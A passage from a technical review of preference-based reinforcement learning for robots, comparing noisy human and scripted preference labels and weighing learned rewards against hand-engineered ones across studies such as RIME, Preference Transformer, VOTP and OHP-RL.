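At 30% wrong labels, PEBBLE failed on most tasks even though it received at least twice as many labels as at 10%. Ties and skips seem to help, and B-Pref found the same on the quadruped. This may be because forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips pushes their scores further apart than they should be. The Hammer results vary too much between runs to support any finer ranking.

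Wrong labels did more harm to methods designed to need fewer labels. Averaged over the five error rates, PEBBLE scored 692 on the walker, compared with 584 for RUNE, 537 for Meta-Reward-Net and 211 for SURF.

### Errors that follow a pattern

When B-Pref's teacher makes random mistakes, it is as likely to err in comparing a firm grip with a wave in the air as in comparing two nearly identical grips. The DAPPER study showed that people have the most trouble with close pairs. Their errors also depend on what the camera shows, as with the claw that only appeared to grasp an object, and on what they pay attention to. Someone watching how far a drawer opens may overlook a scrape along its front in every clip.

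Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. Overlooked scrapes do not, because each new label repeats the same error.

Random errors are also easier to filter out. RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, does this by checking each label against the reward model. Suppose the loss on correct labels is at most $\rho$. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so a wrong answer has a probability of at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, and its loss is at least

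$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, wrong labels have a loss of at least 2.35. RIME uses this bound as its threshold and adds a margin that shrinks during training, since correct labels about new behaviour can also have a high loss. It trains on labels whose loss is below the threshold and reverses any with a loss above 6.9. To give the filter a better start, RIME first trains the reward model to predict the novelty reward from PEBBLE's exploration phase.

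With scripted mistakes, RIME raised the average success rate on the button task from 50% to 86% and the walker's return from 692 to 838, but it made no difference on the cheetah. It still needed more labels as errors increased. With 500 labels, the walker's return fell from 909 when 10% of the labels were wrong to 493 when 30% were wrong, and doubling the labels raised it only to 741.

Cheng and colleagues then asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated hopper to do backflips. The students knew only the goal and gave 100 labels. Almost 40% of these conflicted with a reward function that experts had written for backflips. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

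This result is hard to explain if the students' errors were random. A yes-or-no answer that is randomly wrong 40% of the time carries only about 0.03 bits, so 100 answers carry about 3 bits, compared with 53 bits at a 10% error rate. More likely, many of the "errors" were on close pairs, or the students reasonably disagreed with the experts' formula.

RIME's filter relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions. A randomly reversed label is an exception, so it stands out. But if a labeler consistently overlooks scrapes, the reward model learns that pattern too, and the filter accepts the wrong labels.

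Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested errors of this kind on simulated DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World tasks. In their models, the chance of a wrong label depends on features of the clips, on how similar the clips are, or on how close their rewards are. They found that existing filters have trouble detecting these errors, and that a leading noise-resistant method did much worse in some settings. They also report that vision-language models make errors that resemble these.

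People also disagree with one another, and no filter should remove that disagreement. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that most PbRL studies treat all labels as if they came from one source. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups and trains a reward model and a policy for each. It repeatedly assigns each user to the reward model that best explains that user's good/bad labels, then retrains each reward model mainly on its own group's labels. In simulated locomotion with few and noisy labels, PREC served users better overall than one shared policy or a separate policy for each person.

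### Who the people are

Studies that use human labels usually involve very few people:

| Study | Who answered | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | The researchers | 50 to 200 per behaviour |
| Kim and colleagues, Preference Transformer | The researchers | 100 to 1,000 per dataset |
| An and colleagues, DPPO | The researchers, plus labels from Preference Transformer | 100 to 500 per dataset |
| Shin and colleagues, OPRL | Six people | 100 each |
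| Muslimani and Taylor | 16 people | 40 or 48 per run |
| Cheng and colleagues, RIME | Five students | 100 in total |
| Taranovic and colleagues, PAWS | Ten people | 50 each per task |
| Luu and colleagues, VOTP, real arm | One person | 5 or 10 per task |

The most labels people gave for any one dataset in these studies was 1,000, far fewer than many simulated experiments use, so the studies cannot show how well people would label at that larger scale.

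Several papers also reuse the labels from Preference Transformer, so their results are not independent evidence about people. The researchers who gave these labels followed written rules. For the walker, they ranked a clip lower if the robot was about to fall or walked on one leg, even if it got farther, and compared distances only when the clips were otherwise similar. Such rules make the labels more consistent than an ordinary user's would be. Kim and colleagues also report that some sets of 500 labels took at most ten minutes, or 1.2 seconds per label, which is puzzling because each clip lasts three seconds.

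Kim and colleagues chose expert labelers partly because they expected crowdworkers' answers to be noisy. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) uses crowdworkers, and provides a platform for collecting several kinds of human feedback, large crowdsourced datasets, and standard offline algorithms to test on them. Stored human answers are as repeatable as a scripted teacher's, so every method can learn from the same ones. But they only suit offline learning, because a robot that practises during training will produce new clips that nobody has labeled.

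### The same tasks with both kinds of labels

Kim and colleagues trained three reward models on scripted and human labels for the same simulated datasets. One was the usual network that scores each step separately. The other two, an LSTM (an older type of network with memory) and Preference Transformer, also take earlier steps into account. Each cell shows the average score with scripted labels, then with human labels:

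| Tasks | Plain reward model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 26 → 20 | 39 → 24 | 50 → 49 |
| Hopper and walker | 80 → 62 | 86 → 71 | 80 → 84 |
| Lifting a cube, moving a can | 77 → 73 | 73 → 69 | 78 → 75 |

On the hopper and walker tasks, the LSTM performed best with scripted labels, but Preference Transformer performed best with human labels. Researchers who tested only with a scripted teacher would have chosen the wrong model for these human labelers.

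Kim and colleagues also checked how often the script's labels matched those of the human labelers, and described the disagreement as "quite high across all tasks". In one pair, the script's label favored an ant that was closer to the goal even though it had flipped over.

The ant averages call for some caution. Preference Transformer's average stayed almost the same, but its score fell from 45 to 20 on one large-maze dataset and rose from 23 to 42 on the other. An and colleagues left the mazes out of their own tests because of a bug in which the recordings assume a new random goal in each attempt, while the test always uses the same goal.

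The effect of tuning can also be mistaken for an effect of human labels. On Hopper-medium-replay, the plain reward model scored 63 with scripted labels but 12 with human ones. Hejna and Sadigh later reached 70 on the same dataset, using their own tuned version of such a model with the human labels that Kim and colleagues had released.

Human labels sometimes work better than scripted ones. An and colleagues combined Preference Transformer with two offline algorithms, IQL and CQL. When scripted labels replaced human ones, the CQL version did much worse, while the IQL version and DPPO performed about as well as before. Since both versions used the same type of reward model, the effect of the labels must also depend on the algorithm that trains the policy.

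Luu and colleagues compared scripted and human labels for VOTP, which is given a few labels and infers the rest. The average over seven simulated datasets was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. The comparison lists the same scripted-label result for Plate Slide and Sweep Into, 57.6 with a spread of 5.4. The paper's main results also give 57.6 for both tasks but list a spread of 7.4 for Sweep Into, so only the spread appears to be a copying error.

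The entire drop in VOTP's average comes from the two walker datasets. VOTP's score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on Walker2d-medium-expert and from 66.3 to 59.4 on Walker2d-medium-replay. Without them, the average rises slightly, from 75.2 to 75.6. In the same paper, a policy trained on Walker2d-medium-expert with every reward set to zero scored 100.7, so VOTP with human labels did worse there than training with no preference information.

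Lack of expertise does not explain this, since the walker labels came from the robotics researchers behind Preference Transformer. Four people outside robotics provided the Meta-World labels, and the average there barely changed, from 67.6 to 67.2. The comparison also omits Hopper-medium-replay, where every baseline failed even with a large number of scripted labels.

### How large the gap is

The two studies share four locomotion datasets, and VOTP's human labels for them came from Preference Transformer's collection. This table shows the score with human labels minus the score with scripted ones:

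| Dataset | Plain reward model | LSTM | Preference Transformer | VOTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-replay | −51 | −14 | −10 | – |
| Hopper-medium-expert | −22 | −47 | +30 | +4 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | +6 | +3 | −6 | −7 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | −2 | 0 | 0 | −17 |

Even the sign of the difference changes from one method to the next. Some of this is chance, since many Hopper scores varied by 20 to 40 points between runs. Preference Transformer also used far more labels than VOTP, with 100 or 500 per dataset.

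For manipulation, the average gap is only zero to five points, although the LSTM lost 24 points on one can-moving dataset. People and formulas probably agree more often on these tasks because anyone can see whether a drawer is open or a cube is off the table. The locomotion reward combines speed, staying upright and low effort, and a person watching a video cannot see effort or know how much each part counts.

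All these scores come from the simulator's reward, even for policies trained on human labels. The people who labeled the walker's gaits rejected abnormal ones even when the robot got farther. A policy that learned this preference could score lower despite walking the way they wanted.

Every direct comparison here used offline learning in simulation. When a robot learns by practising, a wrong label also affects which clips it produces next, so the gap between scripted and human labels could be larger or smaller. The comparison is rarely possible on real robots because they have no built-in reward from which a script could generate labels. Luu and colleagues tested VOTP on a real Sawyer arm with five human labels for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. It lifted the banana in 8 of 10 attempts and opened the drawer in 7 of 10, while a policy trained on the same human labels without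 VOTP's inferred ones succeeded in 5 of 10 on each task.

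## Learned rewards against hand-engineered rewards on robots

A real robot has no built-in reward, but an engineer can often write one, using cameras and other sensors to measure its terms. Collecting preference labels is worthwhile only if they lead to a better policy than the engineer's reward would. Few experiments compare the two directly.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would train the same robot twice with the same learning algorithm and the same amount of experience, once on a learned reward and once on a hand-engineered one. Both rewards should take people about the same time to produce, so if labelers spend five hours comparing clips, the engineer should get five hours to write and revise a formula. Someone should then judge the finished policies without using either reward, for example by watching videos without knowing which policy each one shows.

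Studies with scripted teachers cannot meet the last condition, because they use the same reward to generate the labels and evaluate the policy. For example, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward, which showed that little performance was lost by replacing numerical rewards with comparisons, but not whether human judgments would have improved on the hand-engineered reward.

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) compares learned and hand-written rewards for drone acrobatics. In simulation, its preference method achieved 88.4% of the performance of PPO trained on a hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for Preference PPO. That hand-written reward also supplied the synthetic preference labels. But it agreed with human judgments only 60.7% of the time, not far above chance, so a policy could score 100% on this measure and still fly in a way people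 dislike. The learned policies flew loops and a vertical figure-8 on a real 220-gram drone without further training.

### Christiano and colleagues' experiments

The 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues comes closer to a fair test, though it still measured performance by the true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, it compared policies trained on 700 human labels with policies trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted labels and with policies trained on the true reward. A person takes 35 to 58 minutes to give 700 labels.

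With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 scripted labels, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward, possibly because a learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before success, which makes learning easier. Christiano and colleagues add in the conference version that the scale of the rewards or the bonus for varied actions may also explain the difference.

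On the Ant task, where a four-legged robot has to run, human labels worked clearly better than scripted ones. The researchers had told the human labelers to prefer an upright robot and to use speed only as a tiebreaker. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The advantage of human labels therefore came partly from the researchers' priority order, which an engineer could also have tried to put into a formula.

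Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five runs. One of the researchers labeled two of the tasks. The study also removed the usual penalties for large motor torques, because people cannot see torques in a clip.

Human labels worked less well in Atari games, where people gave 5,500 labels per game. On most games, they did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often only matched the results from 40% fewer scripted labels. In Q\*bert, the policy never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, however, people rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the policy beat one trained on the game's score with a similar algorithm.

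For behaviours without a built-in reward, Christiano and colleagues (2017) gave the labels themselves. They taught a simulated hopper to do repeated backflips with 900 labels in less than an hour, and a cheetah to run on one leg with 800. They write that it is unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for such behaviours. Experts have written a backflip reward, which the RIME study used to check labels given by students, but Christiano and colleagues do not compare their backflip with one trained on a hand-engineered reward.

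Unlike a hand-engineered reward, a learned reward also depends on new labels during training. In Pong, some agents trained only with labels collected at the start learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

### The case for writing the reward

A hand-engineered formula can score unlimited experience with almost no extra work, which is especially useful in simulation. Engineers commonly train simulated walking robots with rewards for following a commanded speed and penalties for effort or falling. They use domain randomization, randomly varying friction, mass and motor strength so that the policy can cope with a real robot that differs from the simulator. This requires a lot of experience, and a learned reward model would stay accurate throughout only if a person kept labeling new behaviour.

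On a real robot, a simple success detector may be enough for some tasks. In the *OHP-RL* experiments, a small network took camera images as input and gave a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. With this reward, HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method that also learns from human takeovers, succeeded in 98% of attempts at pressing a bell, but only 36% at pushing a ball and 16% at moving a sandbag.

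Language models have also made rewards easier to write. In Eureka, a system from 2023, a language model writes several reward functions as code, and a separate policy trains on each. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy does best and has the model revise it, using statistics on how each reward term changed during training. In an example with a simulated button from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the best of eight rewards from one round produced a policy with 89% success, and the worst produced one with 0%.

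The same paper compares six such methods on four sets of simulated tasks. REvolve, one of Eureka's successors, did best overall, but the others performed about equally well. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped. The researchers combined a few simple choices into a new method, ERA-S, which outperformed REvolve.

These systems reduce the engineer's work but need a simulator, because a full search in this study trained 40 policies. Most, including Eureka, also use a benchmark score to choose between rewards, so someone must already have defined success. RDA avoids this by having a vision-language model judge images of the robot's attempts, but it was less consistent on assistive and humanoid tasks.

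### How engineers get rewards wrong

Even experts struggle to write rewards for simple tasks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience a small grid world containing food and water. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked.

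Fifty-three percent of participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink forever, because leaving for the food risked losing points on a long walk back. Most participants (83%) rated how good each state seemed in itself, and few considered how the rewards would add up over time.

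Participants also tuned their rewards to one learning algorithm. Of 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had tried another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment with a single reward, the agent was fed for about 139,000 steps with one algorithm and 15,000 with another. Even if learned and hand-engineered rewards are compared using the same algorithm, the result may therefore change with a different one. The study used a grid world rather than a robot, and most participants were students with only an hour to work.

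Professionally built benchmarks have similar faults. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 policies for simulated humanoids earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the benchmark's own hand-written reward. Two of the researchers rated the movements and judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts for hopping backwards or rocking in place could also earn a comparable reward.

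In another task, a simulated arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a second reward described as measuring human preferences, but *Assistax* (2025) explains that this reward is also a formula, with preferred ranges for force and speed and a penalty for repeated contact. A person watching a video might have missed the problem because force is hard to see.

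### Using comparisons to improve a written reward

Preference comparisons can help an engineer tune a hand-written reward formula without replacing it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone saw 15 pairs of clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six people also saw a single score for how well their weights reproduced the expert's choices. Their final rewards led to successful landings 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five, though the groups were small and the results varied widely. The feedback required no policy training between revisions, but even participants with the score changed their weights 44 times on average.

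People can also choose between complete reward functions. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), volunteers watched videos of simulated robots trained on different rewards. Their choices generally led to better rewards in later rounds, but the volunteers found it hard to judge how close a robot hand had brought an object to its target orientation.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to it:

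$$\hat r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r_0(s,a)\big)$$

Here $r_0$ is the fixed prior reward, and $r'$ is a network trained so that the sum fits the preference labels. Suppose a prior based on distance from the drawer handle gives 0.8 for hovering at the handle and 0.3 for pulling it. Corrections of −0.4 and +0.6 change these scores to 0.4 and 0.9, so pulling becomes the better choice. The method rescales the prior to a standard deviation of 1 and limits the correction to between −1 and 1, so the correction can reverse the order of two steps only if their rescaled prior scores differ by less than 2.

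The researchers added this correction to PEBBLE and tested priors written by a person, written by GPT-5 or learned from demonstrations. On two simulated tasks with a scripted teacher, policies trained on the prior alone reached at most 60% success, and adding the correction raised this to 100%. On the button task, the method was also more robust to wrong labels. With 10% of labels wrong, Meta-Reward-Net reached 16% success by itself and 99% with a distance-based prior. With 15% wrong, it reached 2% by itself and 46% with the prior.

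Five volunteers also gave 400 labels for opening a simulated window, and the version with a prior learned faster than PEBBLE. However, the interface showed each clip's total reward above the video, so the labels may not reflect only the volunteers' judgment.

The policies tested on a real Franka arm were trained in simulation from scripted labels. At the last checkpoint tested, the method with a prior, a rough reward formula, succeeded in 100% of attempts at reaching, 95% at pushing, and 95% at picking up a block and moving it to a target. PEBBLE succeeded in 95%, 90% and 0% of attempts at the same tasks, respectively. These results show that a rough formula can make preference learning much faster. The tests did not compare the combination with a complete formula, because no policy trained directly on the scripted teacher's reward was run on the arm. For the reaching task, that reward was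 the negative distance to the target.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik et al., 2026) includes a hand-engineered reward as a baseline in a simulated off-road navigation task. This baseline rewarded progress and penalized collisions, closeness to obstacles and jerky control. Adding a reward learned from 350 human-labeled comparisons raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%.

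Training the added reward with the preference loss alone gave a success rate of 65% to 67%, no better than with the written reward. Penalizing large or rapidly changing rewards raised it to between 75% and 82%. Three judges who did not know which policy they were watching chose the penalized version in 68% to 82% of comparisons, compared with 23% to 33% for the version without the penalty. Most studies lack this kind of independent judgment, although this one used only three judges and a simulator.

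### Interventions on a real arm

*OHP-RL* combines its success detector with preferences from human takeovers. At each takeover, the person's action $a_p$ counts as preferred to the robot's proposed action $a_w$. Along with ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy minimizes

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p \rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w \rVert\big)$$

where $\tilde a$ is the policy's current action. The gate $\beta(s)$ controls how much the preference counts in each state. Its target is $\sigma(Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,\tilde a))$, so the person's action has more influence while the critic still rates it above the policy's own. If the critic gives these actions 0.9 and 0.4, the target is 0.62. Once they are equally good, it falls to 0.5. Training also pushes the gate towards zero in states where nobody intervened.

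These are the success rates on a real Franka arm without human help. SILRI trains an extra network to imitate the takeovers, and HACO learns from the takeovers without the success reward:

| Method | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Preferences helped most with the ball, but OHP-RL still relied on the success reward. Without ordinary reinforcement learning, its success on the bell task fell from 100% to 34%. Replacing the gate's adaptive target with a constant 0.5 in takeover states left success at 100%, but the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4.

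OHP-RL also depended less on precise corrections than SILRI did. When people only moved the arm to a safe area instead of towards the goal, OHP-RL's success on the sandbag task fell from 68% to 52%, while SILRI's fell from 66% to 30%. None of the methods used a detailed hand-written reward, so the experiment does not test how such a reward would compare.

### Which reward suits which task

A formula or success detector is the better starting point for goals that a sensor or camera can check. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on Meta-World. When people and the formula agree this closely about whether a button is pressed, thousands of human comparisons can add little.

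The case for comparisons is stronger when it matters how the robot moves, as in acrobatic flight or the knife-peeling study. It also matters when pressing the bell, since the robot should come down from above. Without the preference term, the policy tended to approach from the side, where it could tip the bell over. But people agree less about the manner of a movement than about its success. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and only 0.54 for naturalness, so a reward learned from one person may not suit another. Qualities that people cannot see, such as contact force, still need a sensor and a written limit.

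The evidence is weakest for long tasks. A success detector gives no guidance until the end, and *OHP-RL* reports that learning becomes harder as tasks get longer. A single overall preference can also fail. It did on a toast-plating task in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, where separate comparisons for each quality worked much better. A written reward for each stage could provide earlier guidance, but it would also give the robot more opportunities to collect reward without finishing the task, as the arm that held on to its Lego brick did. None of these studies compares a staged reward with human preferences on a long task with a real robot.
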